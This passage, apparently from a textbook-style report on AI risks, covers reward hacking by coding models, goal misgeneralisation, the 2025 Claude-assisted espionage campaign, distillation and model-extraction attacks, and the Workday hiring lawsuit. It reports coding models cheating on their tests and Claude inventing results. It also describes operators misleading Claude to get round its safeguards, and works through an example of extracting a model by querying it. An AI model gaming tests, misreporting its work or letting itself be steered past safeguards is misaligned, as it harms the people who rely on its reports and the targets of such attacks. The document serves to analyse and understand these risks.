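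By this standard, the Waymo cars that stood still at dark traffic signals were fragile. A car that had learned to keep its passengers' journeys short at the expense of everyone else on the road would have driven through the blackout without trouble, and the company would not have been alarmed. Incorrect learning is potentially more dangerous than fragility because a capable system pursuing a bad goal can do more harm than an incompetent one can do by accident.

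The line between fragility and incorrect learning is less clear for systems that only make predictions. The X-ray model's score fell at a new hospital, as a fragile model's would, but it fell partly because the model lost a clue that it should not have used. The model had never been as good at reading lungs as its score at the original hospital implied. Coding models can cheat even on the tasks they trained on, with no change in conditions, so watching for drift would not reveal the problem.

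### Are the builders always to blame?

One could object that incorrect learning is just poor development, and in many individual cases that is right. Someone put the coin at the end of every level, and someone wrote a test that a program could switch off. Developers have known about both problems for years, and a team that trained a coding model today on tests it could bypass with one line of code would have little excuse.

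Careful checking does not find every fault in training tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a large reinforcement learning run whose developers audited their tasks in advance. They still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of task code during the run, as the system became more capable. Some tasks had no problem statement, and others leaked the answer. One public set of programming tasks included the history of the software's later changes, where a model could look up the official repair. The developers found many of these faults only because a system in training had started to exploit them.

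Goal misgeneralisation is a stronger counterexample, because the score contains no error to find. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later study that repeated the CoinRun experiment, found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the usual corner until they had spread the goal over quite a large area. The researchers had no rule for predicting how much variety would be enough. Both games already generated a new layout for every level, which many developers would have considered varied.

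A competent team can also foresee more as the field learns. Developers who had never heard of emergent misalignment could reasonably have treated a little cheating on coding tests as a nuisance. Since November 2025, a team that sees this cheating in its training records and continues anyway has been taking a known risk.

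## Misuse: the 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run software for users. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and alerted victims and authorities. It concluded that spies had been using Claude to target large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Unlike the coding models that cheated on their tests, Claude mostly did what its users asked, and the harm came from the users' purpose.

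Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins, or about one target in seven if a handful means four or five.

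The operators chose the targets and misled Claude about their purpose. They built a program that passed tasks to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude explored each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through the data it obtained. It mostly used ordinary open-source security-testing programs.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People approved the step from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

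The percentage depends on how you measure the work. In one sequence from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did about 3 to 5 percent of the work in these sequences, but they made the most important decisions. The figure also leaves out the time they had spent building the framework.

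Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's account because the company had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that the British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that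 the company had shared indicators privately with firms and laboratories but did not want to publish them. This helps those partners, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's description of the attack.

Others doubted that Claude had done so much by itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had commented on the case that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Regulatory capture means companies gaining control of the rules meant to restrain them.

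Klein conceded part of the point about autonomy. He told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. Claude also had to wait for a person to review its survey of a target before it began testing for weaknesses. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. This roughly fits Anthropic's percentage, because people who do only 10 to 20 percent of the work can complete five to ten times as much. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

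Anthropic's basic account is probably right, because the company had the records of what its model did and published unflattering details, such as the invented results. But outsiders can't confirm the percentage, and Anthropic also sells AI to defenders, so it benefits if people think AI attacks are powerful.

The evidence for Chinese involvement is harder to judge. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and operators who kept office hours and seemed to take a Chinese holiday off. He said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She suggested they may have wanted the attention.

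### Uplift: what the attacker gains from AI

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Researchers address this question by measuring uplift, the difference between what a person achieves with an AI system and what they would achieve with the best alternative. For example, a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the book.

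Some developers include this comparison in their safety rules. One sets its danger threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that this developer does not define how much uplift is material.

Suppose a criminal could attack companies by hand, with free hacking software or with an AI agent:

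| | By hand | Free software | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies attacked per month | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2.5% | 5% | 6% |
| Loss per successful attack | $20,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 |

The best alternative to the agent is the free software, so the uplift is 45,000 / 10,000, or 4.5 times. Comparing the agent with work by hand would give 45 times, which exaggerates what AI adds.

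The increase of 4.5 times is the product of three smaller ones: 3 times as many attacks, 1.2 times the success rate and 1.25 times the loss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also divides the increase into volume, efficacy and target uplift. An experiment that measured only the success rate would find a rise from 5 to 6 percent, which could easily be due to chance, and would miss most of the added harm. The main gain in the 2025 campaign also seems to have been in volume, since Claude worked on several targets at once.

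Researchers can measure uplift by giving AI to a randomly chosen half of a group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but this difference was not statistically significant.

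The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may help more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

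Trials of whether AI helps people hack have already become outdated. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. The tools did not improve results by a statistically significant amount, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The two findings are compatible because a novice has to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, while an agent can do much of the work itself.

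### Attacks with AI agents in 2026

In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced the first personal data breach reported to it in which an AI agent had apparently carried out the attack. According to AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent used a well-known language model. It logged in to an organisation's system and then searched on its own for weaknesses in the application. The weaknesses it found let it open invoices and change personal data.

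The agency got its information from the affected organisation and had not yet analysed the report. It also cautioned that a single case does not establish a trend. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse took the case to imply that the attacker had got past an advanced model's safeguards. That is possible, but the attacker could also have used a model with few safeguards. The agency noted that the use of a particular model does not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider. Misuse differs in this respect from an attack on the AI system itself.

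AI companies see many more cases of misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 percent used Claude to develop attack tools, but only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a network. The researchers scored each account's risk by the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

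Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The ratio of riskier to less risky accounts went from about 0.5 to about 1.3. For detection alone to explain that change, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times better at catching riskier attackers, relative to the others. The analysis covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activities it could describe in enough detail, so it does not show how common misuse is among all users.

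Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the spies' methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and cautions that they are not typical misuse. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) also describes attackers moving from basic prompts to systems of several autonomous agents.

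### Malicious use and off-label use

In all of these cases, someone used AI to do harm. The other kind of misuse, off-label use, means using a system for a purpose that nobody checked it for, which people can do without bad intentions.

It would be dangerous for a hospital to use the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm to decide which patients could safely go home or no longer needed checking. In the earlier example, 6.6 percent of all stays involved sepsis, and the share was still 5.4 percent (442 of 8,194) among stays in which the alarm was silent. Sepsis was therefore only slightly less likely when the alarm was silent. The alarm might still help nurses choose whom to check first.

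The hospital needs clear instructions about what the model can and cannot do, and training for the staff who see its scores. If the hospital still wants to use the model for discharges, it should first test the model for that purpose. Monitoring for malicious users would not help, because the doctors have valid accounts and are making ordinary requests.

Instructions would not have stopped the spies, who hid their purpose because they knew Anthropic would object. Developers have to limit access and monitor activity to guard against malicious users. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now automatically blocks some requests to its most capable models, such as requests for help developing ransomware. Riskier requests that could help either attackers or defenders go through a programme that verifies security professionals.

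These measures also affect innocent users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 90 percent of malicious users and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. For every 10,000 users, it flags about one malicious user and ten innocent ones. A company that banned everyone the monitor flagged would mostly ban innocent users, so people have to investigate the flags.

Attackers can also get around limits on access by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, with requests that blended in with those of the keys' owners. A provider that checks only who opens an account would miss this, so it also has to watch what each account does.

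Some organisations need both kinds of remedy. Suppose a bank's sales staff use its loan model to find people in financial trouble. The bank can tell staff that this is forbidden, which will stop those who had not thought about it. For the rest, it can restrict the scores to loan officers and record who looks them up.

### Why misuse can grow as systems improve

Fragility and poor development usually make a system perform worse under at least some conditions. Developers who test under those conditions can find the fault, and fixing it gives them a better product. But malicious users benefit from the same abilities as everyone else. Claude made the 2025 campaign harder to run by inventing passwords, so if Anthropic makes Claude more accurate for its honest customers, it also removes an obstacle for spies.

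Small improvements in an agent's reliability at each step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attack, its chance of completing the whole attack is 0.9³², or about 3 percent. At 98 percent per step, the chance is 0.98³², or about 52 percent. Real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

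The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack of this length, which starts with the attacker already inside a company network. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Some sceptics of Anthropic's 2025 account had argued that agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human help, which is no longer true.

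Defenders can use better models too, so better models don't necessarily lead to more harm. Anthropic gives this as its reason for continuing to release models with these abilities, and it used Claude to analyse the records of the 2025 campaign. Whether defenders gain as much as attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can fix the weaknesses that AI finds.

Stricter safeguards can also offset some of the added danger. Anthropic's September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says the company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, although it may have missed some. Attackers want such models. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased version of Claude without success.

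Developers can't rely on ordinary performance tests to reveal the risk of misuse, because a more dangerous model may just get better scores. For each new model, they need to measure how much it could help someone do harm, including what its agents can do with little human help, and decide on access limits before they release it.

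## Theft: copying a model through its own answers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly copying Claude's abilities to improve their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In this technique, called distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher" model. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But it complains that these companies did it without permission, using false accounts to reach a service it does not sell in China.

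The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach in normal use. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. It then used internet addresses and other records of the requests to identify the companies. Some of the Moonshot records matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

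None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution, because the records are private. But OpenAI also complained, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to collect answers, according to Just Security.

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks. By September, Anthropic had attributed copying campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies. The seventh, SenseTime, had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

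| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

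### Recovering a small model exactly

Copying the bank's loan model would be much easier than copying Claude. The loan model's score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so if p is the probability of default,

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

If the bank's website reports p, a rival can calculate the left side. The rival also knows every x because it made up the application. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters. A model with 20 inputs has 21 parameters, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to recover all of them.

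Suppose the rival first submits an application with every input set to zero and gets p = 0.269. Since log(0.269/0.731) is about −1.0, b must be −1.0. The rival then sets the first input to 1, leaves the others at zero and gets p = 0.378. The log is now about −0.5, so w₁ is 0.5. Nineteen more queries give the remaining weights. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the bank has, even if it spent ten years collecting the loan records.

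Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They targeted the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, which let customers train models and request predictions from them. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. They copied a credit-risk model on BigML with 1,150 queries in ten and a half minutes, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

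That model was a decision tree, which sorts applicants using a series of questions, so linear equations would not have worked. But BigML returned a confidence value with each prediction, and the researchers used it to identify the path an application had taken through the tree. They changed one input at a time to find the values at which the path changed. They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. After 11,125 queries, the copy matched the original on more than 99.9 percent of inputs.

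Reporting only the decision and keeping p secret makes copying slower but doesn't prevent it. A rival with one approved application and one declined one can try the application halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. After ten queries, the rival knows the border between yes and no to within a thousandth of the original distance. On the border the score equals the bank's cut-off, so each border point gives a linear equation again. Twenty suitable points, found with about 200 queries, are enough to reproduce the bank's decisions almost exactly, though not its probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that hiding the confidence values multiplied the number of queries needed by up to 100 for some kinds of model.

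Theft can also make a model easier to hack. The dishonest broker looking for wording that makes the loan model approve an application has to submit trial applications, which the bank might notice. With a copy of the model, he can run as many trials as he likes in private.

### Copying a language model's behaviour

Copying a large language model by solving equations for its parameters is impractical. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that this method takes one to four queries per parameter and requires the attacker to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parameters fit together. A model with a trillion parameters would take at least a trillion queries.

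The answers also contain too little information. Suppose that each of the trillion parameters takes up 16 bits, for a total of 16 trillion bits, and that the average answer is 1,000 tokens long. Sixteen million answers then contain 16 billion tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the answers contain at most 272 billion bits, less than 2 percent of the parameters' total. The real share would be far lower because most words in a sentence are fairly predictable.

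Distillation avoids this problem because the student has its own parameters and is usually a capable language model already. In the simplest version, training charges the student −log q for each token of the teacher's answer, where q is the probability that the student gave that token. If the teacher chooses token y with probability p(y), the average charge is

−Σ p(y) log q(y),

which is lowest when q(y) equals p(y) for every token. Training therefore pushes the student to answer as the teacher would, with whatever parameters achieve that. The match is likely to be closest on questions similar to those the copier asked. Elsewhere, the student relies more on its earlier training.

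A copier who wants only one skill may not need many answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They published their method and warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

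People who copy a model especially want its step-by-step reasoning, because it shows the copy how to reach an answer. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, which Anthropic says makes the transcripts less useful for training.

### Government action and Chinese developers

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of making distillation the core of their development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. The last measure could harm honest customers, because anyone wrongly suspected would get worse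 answers without being told.

Parts of the warning are imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of those two models.

American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

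American developers' defences have begun to slow at least one Chinese company. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same person said the release could slip into 2027 because of a US rule, in effect since November 19, that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. That forecast does not depend on the safeguards against distillation.

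Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic agrees with Washington, but it competes with these companies, and its account supports the chip controls it has long campaigned for.

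The delay at Z.AI suggests that distillation matters, but not that it explains most of the progress. In the same month, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, and credited a new design for its performance. Better evidence should come in 2027. If the defences hold and Chinese developers still keep pace, distillation was less important than the US government believes. The chip rule will complicate the comparison because it took effect at about the same time.

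These defences may not stop copying. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. One developer's precautions can send copiers to its competitors, which supports the agencies' advice to share information.

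### Stealing files and designs

A thief who takes a model's parameter file gets an exact copy at once, without sending the model any questions, and can train the copy further to remove its safeguards. However, the best-documented recent theft from an AI company involved designs rather than parameters.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began taking confidential documents three years later, while a Chinese technology start-up was recruiting him. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of trade secrets about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

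On August 20 the judge overturned Ding's espionage convictions, ruling that there was too little evidence that he had meant or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge upheld the other counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

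Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Ding received a total of one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

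Also in October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights (the parameters). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

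1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal gangs and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' highest-priority operations

Ding was an insider, so stopping someone like him would take level 3. The higher levels are expensive and make it harder for a company's own researchers to work with their models.

The size of the model file helps the defenders. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each make a two-terabyte file, which a thief could copy in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second. If the company limits unapproved transfers out of the system to one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes about five and a half years. This limit helps much less against distillation, because the company has to send out answers to earn money. Sixteen billion tokens of text would fit into roughly 60 gigabytes, and the company would send them out itself,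 along with its answers to every other customer.

### Is distillation really theft?

The campaigns that Anthropic describes meet the working definition of theft, since they copied a model's abilities without permission. But there are good reasons to hesitate to call them theft. Anthropic still has Claude, which works as well as before. Some copiers use ordinary paid accounts, and companies that sell answers generally expect customers to learn from those answers. The developers who complain about copying have also trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

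The legal position is also unsettled. AsiaOne's flat statement that distillation is not illegal is true of the technique, but American law gives developers at least three possible claims against someone who uses it to copy their models.

The most straightforward legal claim is breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and the three US agencies say that the Chinese companies violated such terms. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. An American developer that won in court could still have trouble collecting damages in China.

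Trade-secret law carries heavier penalties, as Ding's case shows. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring that information by improper means, including misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. Copiers can argue that answers sold to millions of customers are not secret and that distillation is reverse engineering. Developers can reply that they hide the model's full reasoning and that opening accounts under false names is misrepresentation.

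An older case gives the developers some support. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a rival's website could amount to stealing a trade secret, even though anyone could request a single quote. A database of quotes is easier to define than a model's abilities, though, so another court might not extend the reasoning to distillation.

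Copyright looks like the weakest claim. American law does not protect text that has no human author, and AI companies' terms commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Copyright also covers a text's wording, not the skill behind it. A developer that defends training on copyrighted books as fair use would also find it hard to argue that training on Claude's answers infringes copyright. It could reply that the books' writers were not trying to sell a rival model, but many writers say that AI products now compete with their books.

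How copiers get access to the model may matter more than any of these claims. Anthropic says that the services supplying the copiers open accounts with stolen credit cards and use API keys stolen from real customers. Both are theft in the ordinary sense, whether or not distillation is. But a university that pays for its account, trains a small model on a few thousand answers and publishes the results has at most broken a contract, and calling that theft too obscures a large difference.

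### Who bears the loss

Copying hurts a model's owner mostly by shortening its lead over competitors. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model and earns $25 million a month from it until a rival catches up. A 24-month lead brings in $600 million, more than the model cost. If copying shortens the lead to 12 months, the developer earns $300 million and never recovers its investment. But a rival that caught up in 12 months through its own research would cause the same loss, so we can't tell from the size of the loss whether anyone did wrong. The argument for stopping copiers is that developers will invest less in new models if others can copy them cheaply.

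Copying can also harm the copying company's customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some of the relayed material contained passwords and company secrets from users who thought they were using a Chinese model. If Anthropic is right, this was a serious breach of those users' trust, and possibly of privacy law, regardless of who owns the answers.

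The risk to the public depends on whether the copy is as safe as the original. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer, and there is good reason to expect this. Some safeguards, such as the monitoring that blocks requests and bans accounts, are outside the model, so a student trained on its answers cannot learn them. The student could learn the model's refusals, but only if the copier asks dangerous questions and keeps the refusals in the training data. A copier who wants a model that is better at programming has little reason to do either.

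Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cybersecurity tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is probably because better general reasoning helps with nearly every task. A developer can add its own safeguards to a distilled model, but if it releases the parameters publicly, users can remove those safeguards with further training.

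However, the public benefits from cheaper models, which small companies and poorer countries can afford to run. An organisation that adopts one should test its safeguards directly, because answering ordinary questions much as Claude does is no evidence that the model will refuse the same requests.

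## Illegality: Workday's hiring software and the books used to train Claude

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company whose software collects and sorts job applications for more than 11,500 organisations. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer had turned him down. *Mobley v. Workday* is about whether what the software did was lawful. Nobody in the case says that it broke down or was attacked, and it may have done exactly what Workday built it to do.

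Mobley had several reasons to suspect that he was rejected automatically. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) recounts that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another employer rejected him for a role he was already doing as a contractor. His applications showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so a model could have inferred his age and race without being given either. He also alleges that he had to take personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse.

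The rejections themselves are weak evidence of discrimination. Applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 percent, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, a 2026 article from Dayton's BIN 1340. If every application had that chance, about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But chances vary a great deal, and someone with a 2 percent chance each time would have about a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row. To show discrimination, the plaintiffs need to compare groups of applicants.

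### Can applicants sue the maker of the software?

Workday argued that it was only a vendor and that discrimination law applies to employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that applicants could sue it as an agent of those employers, because Mobley alleged that they had given it part of their traditional job, deciding who gets an interview. She reasoned that companies could otherwise escape the law by giving their decisions to software. Lin let the federal disparate impact claims go ahead but dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, for lack of specific facts. She also dismissed a claim under California law but allowed Mobley to amend it.

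HR Dive (2024) reported Lin's finding that the software was not "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". Under the ruling, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and ignored the older ones. Workday's position therefore depends partly on how much its tools do beyond applying employers' criteria.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward on behalf of a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. To be included, applicants must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI and not recommended, and the AI must then have either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. One of the tools,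 Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and a "low" result could qualify an applicant for the group.

At this stage, the plaintiffs needed only a plausible claim that one common policy had affected them all. The ruling's only immediate effect was that others would be notified and could join. Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that if the group was that large, it was because the plaintiffs had plausibly accused Workday of discriminating on that scale. More than 15,000 people have joined.

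The plaintiffs have since widened the case. In June 2026 Lin let them proceed under California law. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin also allowed a claim that the software counts signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, against applicants. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

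Workday denies all of it and says its tools look only at job qualifications. It told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. On November 10, 2026, it opposed the new classes and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer chooses which features to switch on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

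One of Workday's arguments is that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison would miss even a large effect unless someone counted outcomes over many thousands of applications. Suppose the feature cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 5 percent to 3 percent. One application to each of the 112 employers would then produce about three interviews instead of five or six, a gap that could easily be due to luck.

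### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, the same idea that Massachusetts used against the lender Earnest. They have to identify a policy and show that it causes significantly more harm to a protected group than to others. They don't have to prove intent. In a race or sex case, the employer can defend the policy as job-related and necessary for the business, but the plaintiffs can still win by identifying an equally good, less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The defence is easier in an age case because the employer only needs a reasonable ground other than age.

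American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step in 1978. It compares the groups' selection rates, and a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose that a screening tool passes 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 36 of 100 in another. The ratio is

0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60,

well below 0.80. To reach 0.80, the tool would have to pass 48 applicants in the second group.

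A low ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may have a good defence. It does not even prove that the tool treats the groups differently, since the ratio ignores how many people applied:

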